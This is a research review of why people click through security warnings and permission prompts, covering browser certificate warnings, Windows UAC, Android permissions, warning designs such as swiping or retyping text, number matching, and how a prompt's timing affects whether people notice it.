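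Familiarity with a site doesn't fully explain whether people heed a warning about it. Depending on the day, people clicked through between 15.6% and 54.3% of the warnings about sites they had visited before. Almuhimedi and colleagues expected the overall rate to rise on days when more of the blocked sites were familiar, but it didn't. They suggest that news reports or the appeal of particular sites may also matter. In February 2013, a compromised advertising network triggered warnings on YouTube, ABC News and other popular sites. Several news outlets advised people to heed the warnings, and the click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%. This was a single episode, but the drop is hard to explain if most people were clicking by reflex.

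### Approving changes to Windows

Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which asks for approval before a program makes a system-level change, such as installing software or turning off the firewall. Fathi (2008), a Microsoft vice president, reported in the post *User Account Control* that people using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. Fathi was concerned that people were responding out of habit.

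As with coding agents, a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because people often see these prompts after telling the computer to do something. One customer complained about this. Better evidence comes from a laboratory study in which only 13% of participants could explain specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. With new designs for Windows 7, 83% could, so the wording and layout of the old prompt may have caused much of the problem.

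Meanwhile, the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, partly because software makers rewrote programs that had requested administrator rights they didn't need. The approval rate still rose slightly, so seeing fewer prompts did not visibly make people more selective.

Microsoft reduced the number of prompts further in Windows 7. The new default setting asked for approval when a program tried to change the system, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Users could also install updates and drivers from Windows Update without a prompt, according to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*. Microsoft estimated that users would see 29% fewer prompts overall, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

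Before choosing this default, Microsoft compared it with the old setting in two groups of ordinary users. DeVaan (2009), in *Update on UAC*, reported that people became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, which lasted at most a day. About one session in seven had more than two prompts under the old setting, compared with one in 24 under the new one. The two groups had about the same rate of malware infection.

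The extra prompts therefore seem to have protected hardly anyone, perhaps because, as DeVaan notes, well-designed malware avoids actions that trigger a prompt. But the post doesn't give the number of users or infections, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

### Never noticing the permissions

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that early Android phones displayed before installing an app. The team surveyed 308 users online and observed others in a laboratory. In the laboratory, 17% of participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% were unaware that permissions existed (Egelman, 2012, a talk by a team member). That leaves about 41% who knew of them but didn't look.

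Some of what looks like fatigue in everyday use may come from people never having learned what to look for. Repetition might explain why people skip a list they know about, but it is a less convincing explanation for people who don't know the list exists, since they may never have paid attention to it. By contrast, students in the three-week permission experiment knew exactly what to refuse and at first rejected most of the risky apps.

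### Did people read before they clicked?

The browser figures show that a warning can turn most people away from a dangerous site. But telemetry records only what people did, so researchers have had to look for indirect signs that they read the warnings.

The time people spend on a warning is one sign of how much attention they pay to it. In Chrome, 47% of the people who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a paragraph. Among those who left, 47% had decided within 3.5 seconds. But a quick click on a familiar warning isn't always careless.

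Click-through rates also varied by type of certificate error. Untrusted issuers caused 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of these. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and people clicked through 57.4% of those. People also dealt with the more common error faster, taking a median of about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue.

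Another explanation they mention is that a site with an untrusted issuer produces the error on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that worked yesterday. Telemetry can't show whether visitors had stopped noticing the warning or had correctly concluded that it meant nothing new.

Other clicks show that at least some people were thinking about the warnings. Firefox's final certificate dialog had a box, ticked by default, that made the exception permanent. Users unticked it in 21.3% of cases, which suggests that they remained wary of the site. But people clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

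In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they responded to real warnings. The users' reasons for continuing or turning back varied with the situation. Reeder and colleagues conclude that no single failure, such as habituation, explains why modern warnings sometimes don't work, and that designers will have to fix many smaller misunderstandings.

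This is good evidence that many people have reasons for what they do, but weaker evidence against habituation, because someone who barely looked at a warning may still give a sensible reason afterward.

Browsers have changed a great deal since 2013, and more recent telemetry covers a different kind of message, the permission prompt. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) analyzed prompts shown on more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome during 28 days ending in June 2023. A certificate warning replaces the whole page, but these prompts appear just below the address bar, and users can ignore them and keep browsing. Users can also click an "x" to dismiss a prompt, which refuses access only for that visit. The table combines the figures that Harbach gives separately for prompts with and without a recent click or keypress on the page. It leaves out requests that Chrome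 hid, for example because it predicted that the user would refuse.

| Website asks for | Ignored | Dismissed | Allowed | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 41% | 37% | 12% | 11% |
| Location | 51% | 31% | 11% | 7% |
| Microphone | 7% | 25% | 63% | 6% |
| Camera | 6% | 20% | 69% | 6% |

People respond differently to different prompts. They usually allow the camera and microphone, perhaps because they are joining a video call, and rarely allow notifications. In a survey immediately after the decision, 73% of those who allowed a request gave at least one reason that Harbach classes as rational, such as wanting a feature or trusting the site. About 17% gave a problematic reason, such as wanting the prompt to go away. But only about 1% of the people invited took part, and people who close every prompt without reading it would probably have closed the survey too.

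Users ignored 43% of the prompts across all four types. A website gets no access if the user ignores its request, so ignoring a prompt has the same immediate effect as refusing it. The telemetry is the same whether the user read the request and chose not to answer or never saw it.

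## Is clicking through a warning a lapse or a reasonable choice?

Clicking through a warning can be a lapse or a reasonable choice, and the experiment that best separates the two found signs of both. People may click by reflex because repetition has dulled their attention or made clicking a habit. Or they may have learned that warnings rarely matter, so they skip them to save time. The two look the same in telemetry because in both cases people click quickly and move on.

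### What does it cost to follow advice?

Cormac Herley makes the best-known case for the second account in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argues that people who ignore security advice are usually being rational, because following it takes everyone a little time every day, whereas an attack harms only a few people. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes each user more than about one second a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

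Herley applied this to the advice that people should check web addresses for signs of phishing. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Financial losses from phishing were also small, at about 33 cents a year per adult online in the United States, and banks generally refunded their customers.

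Herley was most critical of certificate warnings, finding no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. Phishing sites almost never used certificates at the time, so they didn't trigger the warnings. Herley concluded that, to a good approximation, 100% of certificate warnings were false alarms.

That conclusion is less well supported than the arithmetic on phishing. A person who heeds a warning about a real attack usually never learns that the attack was real, so few such cases would be known. Herley also observes that attackers went without certificates to avoid the risk of a warning. Certificate warnings may therefore prevent some attacks without appearing, and a count of false alarms leaves out that benefit.

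Herley's argument is also stronger against daily advice than against a warning that appears only when the software has detected something. Malware warnings are rare, take a few seconds, and are nearly always right. Someone who weighed effort against benefit as Herley describes would heed them more often than certificate warnings, and browser users in 2013 did.

### A limited budget for compliance

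For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored security rules. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and to the company. Beautement and colleagues propose that employees have a limited budget for compliance, which managers should treat like a financial one. Herley (2014), in *More is Not the Answer*, writes that when this budget runs out, people respond to further demands by looking for ways around them.

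The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* add that the perceived burden of a task matters more than its measurable burden, and that the burden adds up across tasks. An employee might dismiss a warning because a password rule used up their patience an hour earlier. *Comply or die is dead*, a later study of 126 employees, again lists a perceived conflict between security and productive work among the reasons for ignoring the rules.

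Interviews tend to favor this kind of explanation, because people can report their reasons but not a loss of attention they never noticed. But researchers could test the budget explanation. If it is right, employees should heed more warnings after their company stops requiring frequent password changes. Habituation gives no reason to expect that, since the warnings would be the same.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

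A warning can be highly accurate and still be wrong almost every time it appears. Suppose one website visit in 10,000 is to a dangerous site, and a browser judges dangerous and safe visits correctly 99% of the time. In a million visits, 100 are to dangerous sites, and the browser warns about 99 of them. It also warns about 1% of the 999,900 safe visits, adding 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 warnings are real, or about one in 102.

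In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous cases that trigger a warning, and *f* the share of safe cases that do, then the share of warnings that are real is:

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When danger is rare, *f* matters far more than *h*. The table keeps the danger at one in 10,000 and changes the warning.

| Dangerous sites caught | Safe sites flagged | Real warnings per million visits | False alarms per million visits | Share of warnings that are real |
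|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

Catching every dangerous site barely changes the first result, but flagging a hundredth as many safe sites makes half of the warnings correct. A warning that rarely flags safe sites is far more believable than the first one, even if it misses half of the dangerous sites.

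A warning that is real one time in 102 is still useful, because danger is about a hundred times more likely once it appears than it was before. Whether people should ignore it depends on what they can learn by reading it. Suppose that clicking through a real warning leads to ten hours of repairs. If ten seconds of reading would show whether a warning is real, a person could read all 102 in 17 minutes and avoid the repairs, so clicking through without reading would be a mistake.

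If reading doesn't help, the only protection is to turn back all 102 times. That is worthwhile only if each abandoned visit loses the user less than about six minutes. Reading often doesn't help with certificate warnings or with an agent's request to run a command that the user can't understand.

### People answer alarms about as often as they are true

Laboratory experiments suggest that people adjust their responses to how often alarms are true. In experiments described in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, and then called it off. When the threat came again, they showed less fear. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on another task. Most students answered the alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a pattern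 called probability matching.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found a similar pattern. Operators followed more alarms without checking as the share of true alarms rose, and more often looked at other information before deciding when alarms were less trustworthy.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is sensitive to evidence, but it isn't the best strategy. Suppose 25% of alarms are true, a missed danger and a needless response are equally harmful, and there is no way to check. A person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time. If a missed danger is far more harmful than a needless response, answering every alarm may be best, but matching produces the same response rate in both cases.

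In Schuler's experiment, participants looked for threats in images while also doing a tracking task. Over time, their responses moved toward the strategy Schuler had calculated as optimal, and they gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to concentrate on tracking. That looks like a deliberate trade. However, participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, whereas people who click through a real warning may not find out for weeks, if ever.

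Other researchers have asked when an alarm becomes so unreliable that people would do better without it. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed earlier experiments and put the threshold at about 70% reliability. In *Separation Management* (2012), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues re-estimated it from 12 studies using a more formal method. They got 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%, so the threshold is very uncertain. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable helped people detect signals, but one that was 60% reliable did not.

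These figures are easy to misuse because "reliability" here means the share of all judgments that are correct, including every time the alarm correctly stays silent. The browser warning in the first row of the table is 99% reliable, far above any proposed threshold, even though 99% of its warnings are false. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above their interval if they counted a large set of correct silences and below it if they counted none. They looked for a threshold based on the share of alerts that are real, which is closer to what users experience, but the data were too noisy to give one.

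People may also keep depending on a bad alarm even when they would perform better by ignoring it, according to the 2007 article *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Someone who accurately weighed the alarm's benefits and drawbacks would stop depending on it.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

Even people who are trying to find a danger miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target, a task modeled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

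Later experiments by Wolfe's team suggest that people could still tell targets from other objects but demanded more evidence before reporting one. Demanding more evidence is sensible if all errors are equally bad, since "nothing there" is nearly always correct, but it is dangerous when the rare target is a bomb. Most of the team's attempts to correct this shift failed. Short retraining periods worked when targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right.

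Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff attributed the extra misses to something closer to reflex. When they let people correct their previous answer, most of those misses disappeared, as if people had seen the target just after pressing the wrong key. Wolfe's team found that corrections helped much less in its own, harder searches. Both kinds of error may matter for warnings, since someone reading the hundredth prompt may judge it too leniently or notice the problem just after clicking.

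### Signs of reflex

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) showed 100 people certificate warnings as they logged in to their own bank and as they looked up a book in a library catalog. With the browsers then in use, people continued past the warning almost as often for the bank as for the library. A person weighing the risks should be much more careful with a bank password than with a book search. But some participants continued because they trusted the bank's site more than the library's, so they were reasoning mistakenly rather than clicking by reflex.

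Krol, Moroz and Sasse (2012), in *Don't work. Can't work?*, asked 120 people to bring their own laptops to a test of a tool that summarized academic articles. Because they used their own machines, they had something to lose, unlike participants using a laboratory's computer. One of the articles triggered a warning about downloading a PDF file. Everyone noticed the warning, but 98 people (82%) downloaded the file anyway.

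Krol and colleagues blame frequent exposure and false alarms. Everyone noticed the warning, so the cause can't be that people missed it entirely. They may have clicked out of habit or decided that a PDF of an academic article was probably safe, and the download rate fits both explanations.

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) provides stronger evidence that appearance matters. Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more often people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary reduced acceptance, although social psychology research had suggested that politeness would increase it. Böhme and Köpsell think people had got used to license agreements they must accept to continue, and that similar dialogs triggered the same response.

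Accepting anything that looks like a license agreement may have begun as a reasonable shortcut, even for these users, who had chosen a privacy tool and might be expected to read a consent request more carefully than most people. Refusing a license usually means not getting the software, so reading it rarely changes what a person does. The shortcut fails when a dialog looks the same but offers a real choice.

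### Which explanation fits, and what should designers change?

An experiment can separate the two accounts by changing either the stakes or the warning while keeping the other the same. Raising the stakes should make people more careful if they are weighing the consequences, while changing how the warning looks or works should help if they are clicking by reflex.

The second experiment by Busse and colleagues, with the signed messages, varied both the money at stake and whether people had already seen a series of dialogs. Money at stake made people more careful, while seeing twenty plain dialogs beforehand made them less so. The design that made people swipe across the text removed almost all of the effect of repetition, although the estimate is imprecise. The best-fitting statistical model did not include an interaction between money and repetition. Money thus seems to have made people more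 careful in general without protecting them from repetition, as one would expect if clicking through is partly a lapse and partly a reasonable choice.

Dangerous messages were rarer for the people who had seen twenty dialogs, but this was true with both designs, so a reasonable expectation of safety can't by itself explain the difference between the designs. However, someone who has to drag the cursor across a sentence saves little time by not reading it, so even a person weighing time against risk might read more with the swipe.

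If people skip warnings because most are false, the remedy is to show fewer false ones. *Improving SSL warnings* describes the ideal for a browser as "Warn only when under attack". Many certificate errors have harmless causes, such as a wrong clock on the user's computer or the login page of a public Wi-Fi network. If the browser can recognize that the clock is wrong, it can ask the user to fix it instead of warning about an attacker.

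The usual remedy for people who click by reflex is to change how the warning is presented, such as by giving it a new appearance or requiring an action. Herley objects to using design merely to get more effort out of users, because a false alarm that holds their attention longer wastes more of their time. Herley suggests that anyone who adds a demand on users should remove an equal one elsewhere. Reducing false alarms should help both people who click by reflex and people who doubt the warning, because it makes warnings less repetitive and more believable. A new design does not make a warning more believable. But a stricter test for showing warnings usually lets more real dangers through without a warning, as in the last row of the table.

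## Which warning designs keep people reading?

Designs that make people do something with the important text, such as swiping across or retyping it, hold attention best. In one experiment, people using these designs were three to five times as likely to notice that a familiar message had changed as people using a plain dialog. But these designs take time, and some people who read the warning still make the dangerous choice. Gentler designs are quicker but do less to make people read, although one of them led millions of Chrome users to heed certificate warnings they barely understood.

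### Changing how the warning looks

The polymorphic warnings in the brain-scanning experiments came from a longer list. As Vance and colleagues describe, the team first made 12 variations based on earlier warning research and tested them in the scanner. Four held attention better than the rest:

- adding a symbol, such as an exclamation mark
- turning the background red
- making the dialog jiggle as it appears
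- making it zoom in from a smaller size

Vance and colleagues used a larger set of warning variations in the three-week app experiment, including eight animations such as a flash, a flip and a "rubber band" stretch. People kept refusing more risky apps with changing warnings than with static ones (76% against 55% at the end).

That experiment compared the whole set with a single static dialog, so it can't show which variations helped. The scans compared individual variations, but choosing the best four of 12 on a noisy measure tends to make those four look better than they are. A dialog that varies too much also becomes a nuisance. Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers, told BYU News that the trick is to make people "pay attention without being annoyed."

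A one-time change to a warning's pictures or color scheme seems to do very little. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) randomly gave some Chrome users one of six alternative certificate warnings for ten days in August 2013. Three added a picture to Chrome's own warning. The other three were versions of Firefox's warning, which far fewer people clicked through in Firefox. The study's data cover 130,754 showings.

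| Certificate warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| With a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Firefox copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Firefox copy in Google's house style | 55.8% |

The team tried the images of the policeman and the criminal because psychologists had found that people behave more considerately near pictures of watching eyes. The criminal reduced click-through by 1.4 percentage points, and the policeman didn't reduce it. Requiring a second click, as the Firefox copies did, also stopped few people, since 98% of those who made the first click also made the second.

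The picture, the styling and the extra click made no real difference, but copying Firefox's design cut click-through by about 12 percentage points. Felt and colleagues suspected that the wording, the layout or the choice of default button caused the drop.

### Favoring the safe choice

The following year, Felt and seven colleagues tested the wording and the layout separately. They rewrote Chrome's certificate warning without terms such as "certificate", which lowered its reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. They also used the layout to recommend a choice, which they call opinionated design. A bright blue button took people back to safety, while the link to continue was gray text that appeared only after they clicked "Advanced".

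The new wording alone made almost no difference. Adherence was 30.9% with the old warning and 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, but 58.3% with both the new text and the new layout. When Google released the full redesign in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% around the end of the year, which suggests the effect didn't depend on novelty. But most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new one.

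The team mostly failed to make people understand the warning. In short surveys, it showed people the old or new warning text and asked what might happen if they ignored it while checking their email. They could answer that the computer might get malware or that a hacker might read the email. The correct answer was the hacker, which 37.7% chose after reading the old text and 49.2% after reading the new one, about the same as guessing. The team also asked what a hacker could see if people ignored the warning at a bank's website. With either text, 18% correctly chose bank statements. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including the documents on their own computer.

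Opinionated design therefore changes what people do when they don't read. This is useful when turning back is usually right or does little harm. The telemetry doesn't show which warnings involved real attacks, and some of the extra adherence must have come from people abandoning harmless sites. The same approach would work badly for a coding agent's routine prompts. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a layout that steers people toward "no" will mostly block work they wanted done.

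### Making people wait, swipe or type

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tried to get people to read the one line that mattered. They designed attractors for it, most of them inhibitive, meaning that they blocked the risky button for a time or until the user did something. People could always cancel immediately. The main designs were:

- **Highlight:** a yellow band starts behind words on the risky button and moves to the important line over two seconds. It blocks nothing by itself, but one version also kept the button inactive for five seconds.
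- **Reveal:** the line disappears, and its letters fade back in over a few seconds, roughly from left to right.
- **Swipe:** the user moves the cursor across the line.
- **Retype:** the user types out the line and can't paste it.
- **Request:** a second pop-up asks the user to look at the line and click "OK".

For comparison, the team included a design that blocked nothing and put the line in yellow text on black, following American guidance for physical warning signs.

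The first experiment involved 2,277 Mechanical Turk workers who thought they were reviewing online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which claimed to need Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in and showed an imitation Windows dialog asking for permission to install it. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for half of the participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for the others. The table shows how many people went ahead with the installation. Its middle column counts those who installed the fake and couldn't pick out the publisher's name from a list afterward.

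| Design | Installed the fake | Installed the fake without recognizing the name | Installed the genuine plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 61% | 51% | 63% |
| Request | 55% | 46% | 68% |
| Shorter button text | 48% | 42% | 77% |
| Highlight only | 43% | 34% | 70% |
| Yellow on black | 39% | 32% | 65% |
| Swipe | 36% | 26% | 56% |
| Highlight, then reveal | 34% | 25% | 64% |
| Retype | 32% | 8% | 60% |
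| Highlight, then swipe | 32% | 21% | 67% |
| Highlight with delay | 31% | 15% | 60% |
| Reveal | 30% | 24% | 56% |

With the plain dialog, people installed the fake plug-in almost as often as the genuine one, so the publisher's name hardly affected their decision. Every other design widened the gap between the two install rates, with the highlight followed by a swipe producing the largest gap, 36 percentage points. But each figure comes from only about 95 people, too few to rank the better designs. The swipe alone was not statistically significantly better than the plain dialog (p = 0.11).

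Shorter button text did surprisingly well. Replacing the plain dialog's wordy buttons with "cancel the installation" and "install the software" produced a 29-point gap without making anyone wait. Nearly half of the people still installed the fake software, but the change adds almost no burden for users.

The second experiment used a game that requested "upgraded permissions". The harmless version requested permission to store a website cookie, while the suspicious one requested access to every file on the computer. With the plain dialog, 51% granted the suspicious request, compared with 38% with yellow on black, 32% with the highlight and reveal, 30% with the highlight and swipe, 27% with a five-second delay, 19% with a ten-second delay, and 7% with retyping.

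But people using the new designs also granted the harmless request less often. With the plain dialog, 57% granted it, compared with 36% under the five-second delay, 24% under the ten-second delay and 23% with retyping. Many people apparently gave up instead of reading. The groups using the new designs had only about 30 people each. Only the retyping group told the two requests apart significantly better than the plain dialog group, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they were granting.

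### What survives repetition

In those experiments, each person saw one dialog once. In the third, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people click "Yes" in the same dialog repeatedly, a task the team used again in 2014. The attractors pointed to one line of the dialog, which changed after about 150 seconds to offer an early finish to anyone who clicked "No". Because people get through plain dialogs much faster, the team also tested the two non-blocking designs with a shorter run of 22 dialogs.

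| Design | Typical number of dialogs before the change | Noticed the change immediately | Typical seconds per dialog by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 54 | 14% | 1.1 |
| Plain dialog, shorter run | 22 | 13% | 1.1 |
| Yellow on black | 50 | 15% | 1.0 |
| Yellow on black, shorter run | 22 | 19% | 1.1 |
| Highlight, then swipe | 18 | 43% | 4.5 |
| Highlight, then reveal | 15 | 56% | 7.4 |
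| Swipe | 17 | 58% | 5.1 |
| Highlight with delay | 15 | 59% | 7.5 |
| Retype | 6 | 73% | 15.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the inhibitive designs made people two to three times more likely to decide correctly. The measured rates suggest a larger effect, from about three times the plain dialog's rate for the highlight and swipe to five times for retyping. The yellow-on-black design had done well on a first viewing, but here it did barely better than the plain dialog.

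The comparison favors retyping, though, because retyping was so slow that people had typically seen only six dialogs when the message changed. The researchers also point out that people who found a design annoying had more reason to try the "No" button once it became available.

The 2013 experiment couldn't show whether the attractors lose their effect with repetition, because everyone had dismissed a series of dialogs before the message changed. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this in 2014 by varying the number of dialogs, and the two designs that required people to interact with the line remained effective. But the swipe lost some of its effect when Busse and colleagues repeated the test in 2019, so people can evidently learn to swipe across a line without reading it.

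Busse and colleagues also concluded that swiping might be slower than the original study had suggested. After twenty dialogs, their participants took a median of 4.7 seconds with the swipe, compared with 3.9 seconds in 2014. However, they were also slower with the plain dialog, at 2.0 seconds compared with 1.2, so the swipe added about 2.7 seconds in both studies.

For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, that comes to about four and a half minutes. Retyping, which added almost 15 seconds per dialog in the 2013 experiment, would take about 25 minutes. But swiping is quick only with practice. People took a median of 37 seconds on their first swipe dialog, partly because they had to learn what to do, so swiping is a poor choice for a warning that people see once a year.

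Besides taking time, these designs can create accessibility problems. A swipe requires a pointing device, so a person who navigates by keyboard or screen reader needs another way to answer. Retyping is hard for people with dyslexia, and jiggling or flashing dialogs can bother people who are sensitive to motion. Color can also be a problem. Google's certificate team wanted a yellow background but found that it came close to failing the company's contrast guidelines. Adherence was also five points lower with the yellow version than with the gray one.

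### Shuffled options and audited answers

A dialog can also require users to justify an action. For *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (2007), Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón built an add-on for the email program Thunderbird that questioned people who tried to open a risky attachment. It asked, for instance, whether they knew the sender and had expected the file. If the answers suggested the attachment was malicious, the program explained why and refused to open it.

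People can get past such questions by clicking in the usual place or by lying. The add-on shuffled the answers each time and kept the final option to open the file inactive for a few seconds, to make clicking by habit harder. A second version warned people that their answers would go to their organization's auditors, who could suspend them for answers they couldn't justify. This warning was meant to discourage lying.

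*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) describes a test without audits. Thirteen people played the part of office workers, first with Thunderbird's normal dialogs and then with the new ones. In each round they had ten emails with Word attachments, two of which they needed for their work. The share of unneeded attachments they opened fell from 79% to 52%. They opened nearly all the needed ones in both rounds and took no longer to finish with the new dialogs.

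Shuffling may explain little of the improvement. The new dialogs also gave advice and blocked some attachments, whereas Thunderbird's normal dialogs didn't warn people. The study also dropped five of its 18 recruits because they had opened fewer than half of the unneeded attachments in the first round. This left people with worse first results, and people chosen that way tend to do better the second time even if nothing changes. The participants rated the questions only 2.4 out of 5 for helpfulness, though they said they would be fairly comfortable with such guidance in the future.

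In the 2007 paper, adding audits further reduced the number of unneeded attachments people opened. Fear of consequences is a plausible reason. In Busse and colleagues' experiment where mistakes appeared to cost money, people who lost a larger bonus the first time made slightly fewer mistakes afterward. But audits require someone to read the answers and decide which were unjustified, which Busse and colleagues consider too much work for many settings.

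### Typing a number to sign in

Many employers ask people to confirm a sign-in by tapping "Approve" on their phone. An attacker who has stolen a password can send one request after another until the person gives in or taps by reflex. In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems after sending a contractor repeated requests, one of which the contractor accepted.

Number matching prevents people from letting an attacker in with an absentminded tap. The sign-in screen displays a number, and the person has to type it into the phone app. Someone who isn't signing in has no number to type. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for approvals in its Authenticator app in May 2023. It doesn't help a person who is signing in on a fake page, because the attacker can pass the real number along to them.

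Retyping a publisher's name is supposed to make people read it. Number matching also requires typing, but it works even if people pay no attention, because the number they would need to approve an attacker's login is on the attacker's screen. It would lose that advantage with most prompts from a coding agent, because the developer started the session and would see the number. Typing it would prove that someone was at the keyboard, but not that they had read the command.

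### Do people who read decide better?

Some people read the warning and go ahead anyway. In the plug-in experiment, 31 of the 96 people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft" installed the software, and 23 of them could identify the name afterward. So 24% of this group noticed the name and still installed the software, compared with 10% of those who saw the plain dialog. Retyping did, however, greatly reduce installations by people who hadn't noticed the name.

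In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd spelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the plain dialog saying that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognize. The share of people who installed the fake plug-in fell from 61% to 43%, while 64% still installed the genuine one. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance, but correcting a specific mistaken belief may work as well as some designs that force people to look.

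An earlier study by members of the same team, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2011), found a similar problem among 733 participants. Some redesigned warnings improved people's understanding and made them more motivated to take the safest action. But the researchers couldn't show that people responded differently to high and low risks, so the warnings may have made people more cautious without helping them recognize which situations were dangerous.

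Attractors also require the designer to know which words matter. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues chose an installation dialog partly because only one line, the publisher's name, could reveal the fraud. A coding agent's command has no such fixed line. The danger may be in an option, a folder name or a script that the command starts, so the designer can't know in advance which part to make people swipe or retype.

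## When during a task should a prompt appear?

People notice prompts most reliably when they are waiting for something, and least reliably when they are typing, watching or copying information. In one experiment, the share of people who ignored a security message ranged from 22% to 87% depending on when it appeared. But the moment when people are most likely to notice a prompt may come too late to prevent harm. An update reminder can wait for a pause in the user's work, but a request to approve a payment has to appear before the money is sent.

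### Why busy people handle prompts badly

Dual-task interference is the loss of performance when a person tries to do two things at once, even if both are easy. Psychologists have two main explanations. In the capacity-sharing model, the tasks draw on one limited supply of mental resources, so each gets less. In the bottleneck model, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done badly. Brain studies support both.

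Most research on interruptions has measured how much they slow the interrupted work and make it more stressful. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) instead measured how well people dealt with the interruptions themselves, which were security messages.

Interference differs from habituation because it needs no repetition. Someone who is busy can mishandle the first prompt they ever see.

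### Remembering a code in the scanner

Jenkins and colleagues first taught 24 people which browser-extension permissions were malicious and made them pass a quiz. In the brain scanner, participants had five seconds to memorize a seven-digit code and later had to pick it out from among five others. They also saw permission warnings and had to reject any that listed a malicious permission and accept the rest. Each person saw 18 warnings in each of three conditions, in random order.

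| When the warning appeared | Responses that went against the training |
|---|---|
| While the person was holding a code in memory | 22.9% |
| Just after the person had picked out the code | 8.8% |
| With no code to remember | 7.4% |

Waiting until people had finished with the code removed nearly all the interference, and the small difference between the last two conditions was not statistically significant. The statistical tests overstate the certainty because they treat the 432 responses in each condition as independent, although they came from only 24 people. Still, the error rate was more than twice as high when the warning arrived in the middle of the task.

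Jenkins and colleagues conclude from the scans that busy people made more errors because they had trouble recalling what they had learned about the permissions. The medial temporal lobe, which helps people retrieve facts from memory, was less active when a warning interrupted the memory task than when people had only the warning to deal with. People whose activity dropped more also tended to make more additional errors, and the drop explained about 27% of the variation in those errors. The habituation scans had pointed to a different problem, that people look less closely at a warning they have seen before.

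### One message at nine moments

The second experiment used a real Chrome message that offered to remove unwanted software when the browser detected that malware had changed its settings. Google's engineers helped the team choose when to show it.

The participants were 856 Mechanical Turk workers who thought they were helping build an archive of online videos. They watched a 30-second commercial, went to a second website, and described the video in at least 25 words. They then waited ten seconds while the site appeared to process it, and copied a confirmation code to another page to get paid. The message appeared once for each person, at one of nine randomly assigned moments.

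| When the message appeared | Ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| On switching to the second website | 46.3% |
| While moving the cursor to close the window | 74.5% |
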